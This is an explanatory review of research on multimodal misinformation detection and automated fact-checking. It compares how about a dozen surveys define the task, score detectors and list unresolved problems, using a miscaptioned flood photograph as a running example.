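# Multimodal Misinformation Detection and Automated Fact-Checking: The Open Challenges Named by Surveys and the Evidence on Them

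## What multimodal misinformation is and how detectors are scored

Multimodal misinformation is false or misleading content that uses more than one modality (text, image, audio or video), such as a real photograph with a false caption. The term applies whether or not the person sharing the content means to mislead. Fact-checkers want software that finds such content largely because they cannot keep up by hand. *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that one professional needs about a day to debunk a typical claim and write the article. It also states that posts with pictures or video spread faster than text alone.

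An unedited photograph and a true caption can mislead when paired. For example, someone could post a 2014 photograph of a flooded high street with a caption giving the town and date of a real 2022 flood elsewhere. Software that searches the pixels for signs of editing would find none, and software that compares the caption with the news would find that it matches, because the only false part is the implied claim that the photograph shows the 2022 flood.

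### The forms it takes

A claim is multimodal when it depends on a picture or video. In *AMMeBa* (2024), a study by Google and several fact-checking organisations, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues had human raters sort the images behind published fact-checks. The raters counted a claim as media-based only if removing the picture or video would leave the claim incoherent, without evidence or much weaker. A false article about vaccines would not count just because it had a stock photo of a syringe above it.

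In manipulated media, the form most people think of, someone edits or generates the image, audio or video itself, and the change supports the claim. *AMMeBa* gives the example of a photograph of a flooded subway with a shark added. *How to spot misleading images online* (2020), by the British charity Full Fact, describes a picture of the former Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn with a poppy pin edited onto his suit, bearing the words "lets forget". People wear poppies in November, but a woman behind him wore what looked like a daffodil pin, which people wear in March. A deepfake is manipulated media made with AI, while a "cheap fake" needs only ordinary tools, such as one that slows a video down. Akhtar and colleagues point out that people also attach manipulated pictures to true claims to make them more convincing, so proof of editing does not show that the claim is false.

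An out-of-context image is an unaltered image with text that misstates what, where, when or whom it shows. Making one takes no skill beyond finding a suitable picture. The flood photo is one example. Another is a picture of people praying in Tahrir Square, Cairo, in November 2011, which Full Fact found circulating as a London rally for the activist Tommy Robinson and Donald Trump. Dufour and colleagues subdivide these images by which fact is wrong, which can be the date, location, identity or circumstances (such as a celebration presented as a riot). The flood caption gets at least the date and the place wrong.

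Sometimes a picture or video only carries a false statement, printed on a meme or spoken in a clip. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image on the social network X stating that the Washington Wizards basketball team had not won a playoff series since 1979, although the team won one in 2017. Before a computer can check such a post, it has to extract the words by reading the text in the image or transcribing the speech.

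The last form is true content arranged to mislead. Abdali, Shaham and Krishnamachari (2022), in *Multi-modal Misinformation Detection*, describe a post that pairs the words "vaccines do this" with a graphic photograph of a dead person. Neither the words nor the photograph is misinformation alone, but together they blame the death on vaccines without evidence. Borenstein and colleagues call an image "slanted" when a post identifies it correctly but draws a misleading conclusion from it. Their examples include a post announcing that Apple and Google had banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on all devices, when the restriction applied only in parts of Europe. Similarly, a post about a flood could show the right photograph with the right date but claim that "the whole city is under water" when only one street was.

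These forms can be hard to tell apart. Two of the *MMMMM* researchers, who had written the definitions themselves, separately labelled 100 posts with the finished scheme. They agreed on the mechanism for 65.2 per cent and on the finer sub-type for 56.8 per cent. Some reference answers in a test that asks models to name a post's form are therefore disputable, and it is unfair to count every mismatch as the model's error. Counts of how often each form circulates depend heavily on who collects the posts.

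### Misinformation, disinformation and "fake news"

Misinformation and disinformation are usually distinguished by intent. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines misinformation as false information that people share without meaning harm, and disinformation as false information that they knowingly share to cause harm. It also defines mal-information as genuine information that people share to cause harm, such as private messages made public. Under these definitions, the same flood post could be misinformation if a resident found the picture in a group chat, believed it and shared it, or disinformation if someone took it from an archive and shared it to discredit the local council.

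Software that receives only the post cannot tell misinformation from disinformation. Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in *Automated Fact Checking*, treat disinformation as a subset of misinformation and accept that fact-checking can help find misinformation without identifying which of it is disinformation. Borenstein and colleagues left intent out of their scheme because annotators cannot judge it reliably from content alone. Usage still varies. Alam, Cresci and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Multimodal Disinformation Detection*, chose the narrower term "disinformation" because they wanted to cover harmfulness as well as falsehood.

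Several surveys avoid the term "fake news". Thorne and Vlachos objected that it had lost its meaning because people used it for things unrelated to truth, especially media organisations on the opposing political side. Alam and colleagues find it too generic and think it draws attention only to veracity. The journalism researchers Posetti and Ireton, who edited UNESCO's 2018 handbook on the subject, call it a weaponised term for discrediting journalism, although they kept it in the handbook's title, struck through on the cover. Abdali and colleagues, however, use "misinformation" and "fake news" interchangeably.

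Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that fake news detection usually assesses whole news articles and may include labels unrelated to veracity, such as satire. A high score on fake news detection is therefore not evidence that a system can check a single claim.

### Detecting and fact-checking

There are two broad ways to build a system, and much of the disagreement about how well the technology works comes from mixing them up.

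A detector labels a post from its picture and caption, sometimes with details such as the time of posting. It is fast and needs no search, which matters when the input is a whole social network. It can also suit manipulated media, where editing may leave traces in the file. Early detectors of out-of-context images tested whether the picture and text agreed with each other, a property called cross-modal consistency. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, a 2026 paper that tested such tools with people, notes that later systems search the web for related images and text to see whether anything supports the claimed context.

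A fact-checking system starts with a claim, the statement to be checked. For every claim, it retrieves evidence, meaning outside material that bears on it, and returns a verdict with a justification, the reasons for the verdict. Journalists work in roughly this way. Thorne and Vlachos noted early on that a model without evidence predicts from a claim's wording, regardless of the state of the world. Guo and colleagues add that such a model will miss well-presented misinformation, including machine-written text.

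In the flood example, a detector receives a picture of brown water in a street and a caption about a flood. The post passes a consistency test because the picture and caption agree. A fact-checking system instead runs a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture on the web, and finds the photograph in a news story from 2014. It gives the verdict "out of context" with a one-sentence justification that the picture is eight years older than the flood in the caption. *MultiCaption* (2026), a study of false claims about images in many languages, notes more generally that in many real cases nobody can reliably assess the caption without the original context.

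If nobody ever published the 2014 picture online, the search returns nothing, which doesn't prove that the caption is true. Full Fact recalls a young man whom people misidentified at a Black Lives Matter protest, and whose friends, rather than a search tool, cleared him. The sources may also be wrong. Most systems assume that their sources can be trusted, which is why Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

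### Embeddings, CLIP and vision-language models

Computers compare texts and images using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text or image. A model learns to give similar content similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that places pictures and texts in a shared space, so that software can measure how well a caption fits a photograph. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In training, the model receives a batch of N pairs and learns to raise the similarity of the N real pairings and lower that of the N² − N wrong ones, according to the chapter on transformers in *Machine Learning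 for Brain Disorders* (2023). A batch of 100 pairs has 100 real pairings and 9,900 wrong ones. The model thus learns whether a text suits a picture. The false flood caption suits its picture well, since both are about a flooded street and nothing in the pixels records the year.

A detector also needs a way to combine the modalities, called fusion. Early fusion joins the numerical representations of the text and image before the model makes a decision. Late fusion uses separate classifiers for the text and image, then averages or otherwise merges their results. Late fusion can miss a case like the vaccine post, because the text and image each pass separately and so their average passes too. Abdali and colleagues report that early fusion often does better for this kind of reason, though it is harder to build.

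A vision-language model is a large AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The same model can work as a detector, labelling the bare post using only what it learned in training, or as a fact-checking system if it is connected to a search tool. Borenstein and colleagues used one, Qwen3.5 27B, for a third job, sorting posts into their categories, and two experts judged 79.3 per cent of its choices of mechanism correct. The model was also given the correction that other users of X had attached to each post, so this figure measures how well it sorts known misinformation and is not a detection rate.

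### How the scores work

Researchers test a system on posts with known labels and count its mistakes. Accuracy is the share of posts the system labels correctly. It is easy to understand, but a system can inflate its score by favouring the more common label.

Precision and recall are calculated for one label at a time. For the label "fake", precision is the share of posts the model labels fake that are fake, and recall is the share of fake posts that the model finds. A model that flags only the most blatant case can have perfect precision but very low recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The macro version of each score is its plain average across all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

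If a test holds 70 fake and 30 real posts and a model labels every post "fake", its accuracy is 70 per cent. For the "fake" label, precision is 70 out of 100 and recall is 70 out of 70, which gives an F1 of 82.4. The model never predicts "real", so for that label recall is 0 out of 30 and precision is 0 divided by 0. Scorers count that precision as 0, so F1 is also 0. Averaging the two labels gives a macro-precision of 35, a macro-recall of 50 and a macro-F1 of 41.2.

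That number can be compared with the scores of two other hypothetical models on the same 100 posts. One labels each post by coin flip, and the other correctly labels 70 per cent of the fake posts and 70 per cent of the real ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-precision | Macro-recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "fake" | 70 | 35 | 50 | 41.2 |
| Flips a coin (average result) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47.9 |
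| Right on 70% of each label | 70 | 67.2 | 70 | 67.4 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the model in the top row from the one in the bottom row, although only the bottom model has learned anything. The top model's macro-F1 is lower than a coin flip's.

Macro-F1 does not solve every scoring problem, because precision still depends on the share of fakes in the data, and test sets usually have a much larger share than an ordinary feed. If the bottom model were run on 10,000 posts from a feed where one post in a hundred is fake, it would catch 70 of the 100 fakes but also flag 2,970 of the 9,900 real posts. Its precision on "fake" would fall from 84.5 per cent in the test to about 2.3 per cent, even though the model is unchanged.

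All of these scores measure only whether the label is correct, regardless of the reasons for it. A partial remedy came in 2018 with FEVER, a dataset of claims for systems to check against Wikipedia, which also scored the evidence. According to Thorne and Vlachos, a correct "supported" or "refuted" label counts as wrong if the system retrieved the wrong sentences. Under a similar rule, a model would get no credit for calling the flood post fake only because most flood pictures in its training data were fake.

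## The main surveys and how they define the task

At least eleven surveys related to multimodal misinformation have appeared since 2021, and they do not all define the task the same way. The flood post, with its 2014 photograph and true 2022 caption, counts as misinformation under only some of their definitions.

### The surveys and how their authors chose the literature

Before the multimodal surveys, Guo and colleagues surveyed automated fact-checking for written claims only. Their pipeline finds a claim, retrieves evidence and gives a verdict with reasons. A system that followed this pipeline exactly would label the flood caption "supported", because it would never receive the photograph.

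Alam and colleagues posted their survey in March 2021 and revised it in September 2022, the year it appeared at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. None of the eleven earlier surveys they listed, on fake news, rumours, propaganda and similar subjects, focused mainly on multimodality. In a 2020 review they cite, 91.3 per cent of 23 fake news models used text and only a handful used images or video. Their survey covers text, images, speech and video, as well as the network through which a post spreads and the timing of that spread.

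Abdali, Shaham and Krishnamachari posted their survey in 2022 and later revised it. They focus on detectors that check for inconsistencies between the modalities of a post, and they divide the work into data, features and models.

The 2023 survey by Akhtar and colleagues is the most closely related to the text-only survey, since three of its six authors worked on both. To decide which modalities to cover, they labelled 9,255 claims by hand. In 28.68 per cent of them, the claim contained an image, video or audio clip, or a checker needed one to settle it. Images accounted for 20.07 percentage points, video for 8.06 and audio for 0.55. The claims came through a Google service that collects published fact-checks, so these figures describe what fact-checkers choose to check, which may differ from what circulates.

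Two surveys from 2025 cover newer topics. *A Survey of Multimodal Fake News Detection*, published in an IEEE journal, sorts detection methods by how the modalities interact. *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms*, by Li, Ai and Hassan, reviews work on sites such as YouTube and TikTok, including studies of audiences and recommendation systems.

Five more surveys appeared in 2026. In January, Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradigm Shift*, reviewed the use of large vision-language models to detect fake news. *From fact verification to understanding misleadingness* (2026), a 41-page preprint from February, approached the task through how different readers interpret a post. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multimodal Fake News Detection*, covered text, images and audio and traced how detection techniques evolved. Hu, Lei and Wang, in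 a 2026 review for the journal *Expert Systems*, contrasted methods that use small models with methods that involve large language models. In June, Gallegos Carvajal, Portelli and colleagues (2026), in *An In-Depth Survey on Multimodal Automatic Fact-Checking Datasets*, reviewed datasets and left out models. They had run into missing images, incompatible labels and partially released data while building their own fact-checking system, and they wrote the survey to help others avoid these problems.

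Surveys vary a lot in how they report their search for papers. Neither Alam and colleagues nor Akhtar and colleagues describe a search procedure. Alam and colleagues warn in one sentence that they may have missed relevant work, and Akhtar and colleagues warn in one sentence that they describe most datasets and models only briefly for lack of space.

Li and colleagues systematically searched Google Scholar for papers from 2014 to 2024 whose titles contained at least one of nine terms for video platforms and at least one of 43 terms for false or misleading content. The search returned 3,645 results, of which 2,815 were academic papers. After removing papers that were off-topic, duplicated, retracted, not in English or not peer-reviewed, they had 296. Because the search was so broad, many of these papers are not about detection. In 142 of them, medical professionals used standard checklists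 to rate the quality of health videos on subjects such as vaccination and cancer. Only 21 proposed a multimodal detection model.

Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues followed citations instead. They collected the datasets cited by every survey in their comparison table, then followed references in the papers behind those datasets until they found nothing new. This and some extra keyword searches produced roughly 65 candidate articles. They excluded datasets from before 2019 as small and outdated, left out audio-only and network data, and ended with 32 papers that introduce 39 datasets.

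### Three stages from claim to justification

Akhtar and colleagues keep the text-only pipeline but change its first and last stages. In the first, which they call claim detection and extraction, a system looks for claims that are checkable, meaning that facts can settle them, and check-worthy, meaning that they matter enough to justify a fact-checker's time. The system must then work out what the claim is, which can be hard because a multimodal post may never put it into words. The claim may be text inside a meme, speech in a clip, or an unspoken assertion that the content is authentic, for example that some footage comes from a certain place. It may also be an ordinary claim supported with doctored evidence, such as a lip-synced video.

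The flood post implies that its photograph is authentic. A system that extracts only the caption will miss the misinformation, because the caption is true. It needs to extract the implied claim, "this photograph shows the town in 2022", which is false and can be checked.

In the evidence stage, a system can treat the post as its own evidence or retrieve outside material. Software that searches an image for traces of editing does the first, which Akhtar and colleagues compare to checking a written claim for logical fallacies without looking anything up. Retrieved material can be in a different modality from the claim, so a written news story can date a photograph. If the flood post had been a video, a typical system in 2023 might not have searched for outside material, because the audio and video datasets that Akhtar and colleagues reviewed that year mostly relied on the content of the clip.

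The last stage produces the verdict, which they split into separate classification tasks for manipulation, out-of-context use and veracity. The flood photograph is unedited but used out of context, so the manipulation label is negative and the out-of-context label is positive. The veracity label depends on which claim the system extracted at the start. It is true if the system extracted only the caption, and false if it extracted the claim that the picture shows the 2022 flood.

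A system also justifies its verdict, and Akhtar and colleagues found three ways of doing this in the literature. The system can mark the misleading part of the post, write an explanation in ordinary language, or highlight the piece of evidence that decided the verdict. In the flood case, it might mark the date in the caption, write that the picture is eight years older than the event, or highlight the dateline of the 2014 story. Human fact-checkers also use justifications to express doubt that a label alone can't convey, such as "the earliest copy we found is from 2014, but the street may be the same one". This matters most when events are still unfolding.

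The strength of this design is that it separates facts that a single label would merge. From "unedited, out of context, caption true", a reader can see exactly what is wrong with the flood post. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how to combine the answers, so whoever builds a product still has to choose what the user sees. Test data rarely help with that choice. Among the datasets that Akhtar and colleagues tabulate for the verdict stage, only r/Fakeddit, a collection of about a million Reddit posts, has labels for all three classifications.

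### A weighted sum of suspicion

Ai and colleagues define the task formally. A system receives a post's media (x), a claim (c) and, optionally, outside context (κ), such as a knowledge base or a record of where an image came from. It returns a single label, 1 for fake or 0 for real, and a rationale that points to specific passages, video frames or image regions.

To get there they break deception into three scores, each between 0 and 1. The authenticity score, F, is high when an image looks tampered with. It compares how probable the image would be among natural photographs with how probable it would be among altered ones. The consistency score, D, is high when the modalities disagree, and amounts to one minus their similarity. The intent score, I, is the estimated probability that the post is manipulative, judged from things like emotional tone, propaganda patterns and what is known of the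 source. The decision then takes this form:

s = h(x, c, κ) + λ_F·F + λ_D·D + λ_I·I

The system labels the post fake if σ(s) > τ, and real otherwise.

Each λ is the weight given to its score. The term h stands for checking the claim against outside material, for example through a search. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold for calling a post fake.

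As an invented example, suppose every weight is 2, the threshold is 0.5, and h is −2 when a search finds nothing suspicious and +2 when it finds a contradiction. The third row is a photograph of a flooded subway with a shark edited in.

| Post | F | D | I | h | s | σ(s) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood photo, search finds nothing | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −2 | −1.4 | 0.20 | Real |
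| Flood photo, search finds the 2014 story | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | +2 | 2.6 | 0.93 | Fake |
| Subway photo with a shark, search finds nothing | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.57 | Fake |

The three scores are the same in both flood rows, so h alone decides the label. The picture is unedited, the caption suits it and the tone is neutral, so the post looks innocent on every score, whatever positive weights are chosen. This is a particular problem for the consistency score, because Ai and colleagues list true media with misleading text among the failures that their three dimensions target. They acknowledge that deceptive posts often stay coherent on the surface and that plain similarity between modalities cannot reliably expose them.

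None of the three scores in the sum can fall below zero, so with positive weights they can only push a post towards "fake", and only h can push it towards "real". If h were 0 for posts about which nobody had found anything, and the threshold were 0.5, the system would call nearly all of them fake. A working version therefore needs either a higher threshold or a negative starting value, which acts as a presumption that posts are real.

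A post that attaches an edited picture to a true claim would also score 0.90 on F, like the shark, and would get the same label if h stayed at −2. Akhtar and colleagues would give such a post two separate answers, "manipulated" and "true". Ai and colleagues use a single label, so the post could be labelled true only if outside confirmation were strong enough to outweigh the tampering, and the reader would not learn that the picture had been edited.

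Ai and colleagues say that a high intent score should not settle a case by itself. Their weighted sum does not guarantee this, because a large enough λ_I would make the intent score decisive on its own. They offer the sum as a more transparent substitute for their fuller, probabilistic version, which could encode the rule through an extra term that represents which combinations of scores and labels are plausible.

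They also require a good rationale to be sufficient and faithful. A rationale is sufficient if adding it raises the model's probability for the label by at least a margin ε. In the table, the 2014 story raises the probability of "fake" from 0.20 to 0.93, a gain of 0.73. A rationale is faithful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model used it to reach its decision. Faithfulness is harder to test, because a model can write a convincing reason that had no part in its decision.

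To train such a system, Ai and colleagues add up separate penalties for errors in the label, the three scores and the rationale. This requires examples with a reference answer for each. The reference answers for intent are doubtful because annotators' judgements of it are unreliable, which is why Borenstein and colleagues left it out of their scheme. A system trained on those judgements would score intent unreliably, and because the penalties are added together, its verdicts would become less reliable too.

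### Separate tasks, types of falsehood and readers

Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues needed definitions that would fit datasets from many different teams, so they described five tasks by what goes in and what comes out:

- Factuality assessment: given a claim, and possibly evidence, decide whether the claim is true.
- Stance detection: given a claim and a piece of evidence, decide whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim.
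- Cross-modal inconsistency: given a claim in at least two modalities, decide whether the way its parts appear together distorts the original message.
- Explanation generation: given a claim, evidence and a verdict, write a summary of the reasons for the verdict.
- Evidence retrieval: given a claim and a set of documents, pick out the relevant ones.

Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues point out that stance detection, which is easily confused with fact-checking, does not assess whether a claim is true. A system could correctly label a hoax website as supporting a hoax. For the flood post, a 2022 news report supports the caption and the 2014 story refutes the claim about the picture. Both stance labels are correct, but someone still has to decide which claim matters.

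Explanation generation, as defined here, starts from a given verdict. A system could do this well and still write a fluent defence of a wrong verdict, which a test of the writing alone would not catch. Ai and colleagues have the system choose the label and the rationale together, so researchers can at least ask whether one led to the other. This difference has limited practical importance for now, because only two of the 39 datasets support explanation generation and one supports evidence retrieval.

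Alam and colleagues instead divide the subject into factuality and harmfulness, and argue that one framework should handle both. They include posts that are true but harmful, as well as hate speech, cyberbullying and violent material. Falsehood does not reliably predict harm. In a study they cite of social media posts about COVID-19, 56 per cent of the false content in Arabic was harmful, against 24 per cent in English. The flood post might only exaggerate the weather, but the same picture with a warning that a dam had failed could send people out onto the roads. A system that scores only truth would treat the two posts alike, which is a problem for a platform that has to decide what to deal with first.

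For images, Alam and colleagues borrow the term "fauxtography" and report a 2018 definition by Zhang and others. Under it, a post qualifies if its image directly supports a false claim or "conveys misinformation of a true claim". The second condition fits the flood post better than any other definition in the surveys, because the claim is true and the image misinforms about it. Zhang and others' detector, FauxBuster, used the comments under a post as well as its picture and text. It could therefore reach the right answer without a search if someone replied that the street in the picture was somewhere else.

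Their factuality heading also covers work that has little to do with factual accuracy. One set of studies tried to distinguish 61 deceptive from 60 truthful courtroom trial videos using transcripts, facial expressions and hand gestures. A sincerely mistaken witness would look truthful on such a test. Akhtar and colleagues note that researchers who classify the veracity of spoken claims often call their task deception detection too, although by 2023 they had largely moved from staged recordings and trials to political debates, where fact-checkers supply the labels. A high score for detecting liars doesn't show whether a system could catch the flood post, which the person sharing it may believe.

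Li and colleagues use a typology of content instead of a procedure. It has seven types of what the misinformation researcher Claire Wardle calls information disorder: satire or parody, false connection (a title or thumbnail that misrepresents the video), misleading content, false context, imposter content, manipulated content and fabricated content. If the flood picture were a clip, it would be false context, which covers old or distant footage that someone has repackaged to look relevant to a current event. But somebody must already know that the footage is old to apply that label, so the typology can sort cases after a check but doesn't help a system make the check.

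*From fact verification to understanding misleadingness* takes a reader-centred approach, in which misleadingness depends on emotion, communicative intent and context, and the same content can lead different audiences to different interpretations. Someone who lives in the town named in the caption would see that the picture shows a different high street. A stranger would accept the picture, and a third person might read the post as a general illustration of flooding and form no false belief. This approach handles posts that mislead by how they arrange accurate parts, which a test of truth alone would pass. However, it does not provide the single correct label that macro-F1 and similar scores need, and the designers of a benchmark based on it would have to specify whose interpretation they are measuring.

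### Where the answers differ

| Survey | What a system must decide | Result for the flood post |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Whether evidence supports a written claim | Supported |
| Abdali and colleagues | Whether the modalities clash | No clash |
| Alam and colleagues | Whether the post is factual, and whether it is harmful | Fauxtography; harm depends on its effects |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Manipulation, out-of-context use and veracity, separately | Unedited; out of context; caption true |
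| Li and colleagues | Which of seven types the content belongs to | False context |
| Ai and colleagues | Fake or real, with a rationale | Fake if a search finds the 2014 story, otherwise real |
| *From fact verification to understanding misleadingness* | How readers interpret the post | Varies by reader |
| Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues | Up to five separate tasks | Inconsistent; the factuality label depends on the claim |

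Some of these differences come from what the system receives. A text-only checker fails on the flood post because it lacks the picture, and a system without search fails because it lacks the 2014 story. Supplying the missing input would fix both failures, but it would not resolve the differences that come from the definitions.

Consistency is the clearest example. Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues define it by whether the pairing distorts the original message. Under this definition, the flood post is inconsistent because the caption changes the photograph's original message, which was about 2014. Ai and colleagues define consistency by similarity of meaning, so the post is consistent because the photograph and caption are both about a flooded town. Two researchers reporting results on "cross-modal inconsistency" could therefore give the same post opposite labels and both be correct under their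 own definitions.

Surveys also file the same dataset under different tasks. The Akhtar survey classifies Factify, a collection of 50,000 items from Twitter, as an out-of-context dataset, while the Gallegos Carvajal survey classifies it as a factuality dataset. The Akhtar survey lists MR2, which has 14,700 posts from Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo, under claim detection, the stage before any checking. The Gallegos Carvajal survey lists it under factuality. A good score on Factify could therefore be read as progress on detecting miscaptioned pictures or on judging the truth of claims, depending on the survey. Comparing systems requires checking the inputs and labels they were tested on, as well as the name of the task.

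### How the surveys sort the methods

When classifying systems rather than defining their task, the recent surveys mostly disagree about what the important change has been. Hu and colleagues separate small models from any system that involves a large language model, and compare the two groups on modelling strategy, factual grounding, robustness and feasibility of deployment. *A Survey of Multimodal Fake News Detection* divides approaches into data-based, entity-based and knowledge-based. Cai and colleagues organise their categories around how the techniques have evolved.

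Ai and colleagues sort detection methods by what researchers do with a vision-language model. The first group leaves the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged and uses a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, or adds a small classifier on top. These methods are quick and carry over well to new material, but the model doesn't adapt to the task. The second group tunes the parameters on misinformation data, either by retraining the whole model or by using a technique such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less computing because it trains only a small set of extra weights. Tuning can teach a model to recognize subtle mismatches and patterns specific to a subject area, but it needs more data and computing than leaving the parameters alone. The third group has the model reason in steps, often by dividing the work among several agents, so that one retrieves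 evidence and another looks for contradictions. Each check then takes longer and costs more to run.

These categories are of limited use for predicting how a system would handle the flood post, because its ability to search for the 2014 story does not depend on whether its parameters are frozen or tuned. The "knowledge-based" category and Hu and colleagues' criterion of factual grounding come closer to separating systems that can search from those that can't.

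### What a literature review can establish

A review is good evidence of what researchers have worked on, and it can reveal gaps that no single experiment could. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 296 papers they reviewed dealt with long YouTube videos and only 27 per cent with short-form video, although short clips had become the main way content circulates online.

Li and colleagues introduce their tally of the seven types as showing variation in the "prevalence" of information disorders across platforms, but it measures how often papers deal with each type, not how often viewers encounter it. Misleading content and false context together make up about 39 per cent of the tally. These shares are an imprecise guide even to the research, because the reviewers assigned more than one type to 289 of the 296 papers, and the results depend heavily on how generously they applied the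 categories.

Reviews also don't rerun experiments. They copy scores from papers whose authors chose their own datasets and baselines, then present the scores in one table as if the models had been compared directly. Li and colleagues list the best F1 scores of 12 video detectors from papers published up to 2024, which range from 0.79 to 0.95. The top score comes from a test on 150 videos and has the smallest listed improvement, 0.002. Readers can't tell from the table whether that model is the best of the 12 or was tested on the easiest videos. Hu and colleagues list the comparability of results among the limitations of the field's evaluation protocols.

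Surveys can differ even on simple facts such as the size of a dataset. News400, a set of news articles with pictures, has 400 items according to Akhtar and colleagues and 6,360 according to Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues. For MOCHEG, a dataset of claims from fact-checking websites, the figures are 21,184 and 15,601 respectively. Both surveys may be right. Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues count samples, and they note that many samples may be combinations of far fewer texts and images. A reader who wants to know how much data a model learned from would need to check the original paper.

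Some surveys produce their own evidence. Akhtar and colleagues labelled thousands of claims, and Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues downloaded datasets and measured them. This original work deserves the same weight as other studies that use the same methods, and more weight than the surveys' summaries of other research.

The surveys also lag behind the field, which depends on fast-changing models. Li and colleagues' survey, published in November 2025, covers literature up to 2024. Ai and colleagues begin their January 2026 survey with examples of vision-language models that range from CLIP to GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023. Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues submitted their paper in September 2025, and it was published at the end of June 2026. Their collection has seven datasets from 2024 and one from 2025, which contains 300 items. A survey's claim that systems cannot yet do something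 is best read as describing systems a year or two older than the survey.

Search methods can lengthen the delay. Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues acknowledge that following citations favours older, well-known datasets, because papers take time to be cited. To correct for this, they searched Google Scholar for work published after 2023, which added several newer datasets. Keyword searches can also miss relevant work. Li and colleagues matched titles only, so they would have missed a study of miscaptioned videos whose title used none of their terms. They also excluded anything without peer review, including preprints, which computer scientists often publish first.

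Finally, the eleven surveys are far from independent of one another. The survey by Akhtar and colleagues shares three authors with the text-only survey whose pipeline it extends. Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues drew their starting list from earlier surveys, and the first five references in Cai and colleagues are other surveys from 2023 to 2025. When several surveys name the same dataset as a standard or the same difficulty as unsolved, they may agree partly because they draw on each other. Claims of novelty also call for caution, since a new survey has to justify its publication to a journal. Ai and colleagues call theirs the first comprehensive survey of large vision-language models in this field, and within months Hu and colleagues had covered much of the same material.

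## The problems the surveys list as unresolved

Most of the surveys end by listing what detectors and fact-checking systems still do badly. Although the surveys review much of the same literature, their lists overlap less than one might expect. More than half of the lists' content is the authors' judgement.

Akhtar and colleagues name five challenges: working out what a multimodal post claims, finding evidence about it, covering languages other than English, detecting manipulation done with tools newer than the detector, and producing justifications. Abdali and colleagues list thirteen, sorted into problems with data, features and models. Alam and colleagues discuss a few major challenges and three research directions, with six more challenges in an appendix. Ai and colleagues propose five research directions and describe the weakness that motivates each.

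The table shows the support each group gives for a problem. "Experiment" means the group cites test results, "count" means it compares existing datasets or papers, and "judgement" means it offers only an argument or an example. "In passing" means the group mentions the problem but does not include it in its list.

| Problem | Alam and colleagues, 2021–22 | Abdali and colleagues, 2022–24 | Akhtar and colleagues, 2023 | Ai and colleagues, 2026 |
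|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining the modalities | Experiment | Judgement | In passing | – |
| Spotting mismatches between modalities | Judgement | Judgement | – | In passing |
| Size and range of datasets | Count | Count | In passing | In passing |
| Coarse or inconsistent labels | Judgement | Count | – | – |
| Other languages and cultures | Judgement | Count | Count | In passing |
| Audio and video | Count | Count | Count | In passing |
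| Working out the claim | – | – | Judgement | – |
| Outside evidence and knowledge | Judgement | – | Judgement | Experiment |
| New events and new kinds of manipulation | Judgement | Judgement | Experiment | Experiment |
| Deliberate evasion | – | Judgement | In passing | Judgement |
| Explaining the verdict | Judgement | Judgement | Count | Judgement |
| Cost and speed | – | Judgement | – | Judgement |
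| Harm as well as falsehood | Count | – | – | – |
| Replies, networks and users | Judgement | – | – | – |
| Reliance on surface cues | – | – | – | Judgement |
| Invented details (hallucination) | – | – | – | Judgement |
| Reasoning about time | – | – | – | In passing |

Excluding passing mentions, the table has 34 entries, of which 20 rest on judgement, ten on counts and four on experiments. Two of the experiments come from related tasks, and the other two directly test how well detectors work on unfamiliar material. Some of the judgements are easy to accept, but they do not show how often or how badly systems fail.

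### Data, labels and languages

The complaints about data have the best support, because they can be checked against the datasets the surveys review. Abdali and colleagues compare ten datasets, all of which consist of images and text. Two add social context, such as who shared a post, and none includes audio or video. Five contain fewer than 18,000 items, while the largest, Fakeddit, has more than a million. CoAID, a collection about COVID-19, has 204 fake news articles and 3,565 true ones. One of the ten, N24News, contains 60,000 genuine *New York Times* articles and no fake ones, so nobody could train a detector on it alone.

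Abdali and colleagues also object to labeling websites rather than articles, because every article from an unreliable site then counts as fake, including the true ones. However, they report earlier in the survey that models trained on site labels and tested on article labels lost almost no accuracy, because the two kinds of label agree so often. The objection is therefore weaker for average scores than for individual posts. For example, a label on the account that shared the flood post would be very weak evidence about the photograph.

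Datasets label misinformation inconsistently, which makes results harder to compare. MuMiN, a collection of fact-checked claims with related Twitter posts, labels "half true" claims as misinformation. ReCOVery, a collection of news articles, bases its labels on ratings of the publisher. The same article could be labelled fake in one dataset and real in the other, so a model's score on the first would be a weak predictor of its score on the second. Abdali and colleagues propose a common labelling standard.

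Alam and colleagues looked for a multimodal dataset with labels for both falsehood and harm and found none. Most of the multimodal datasets in their tables of earlier work covered only two or three modalities. Both findings apply to the literature up to 2022.

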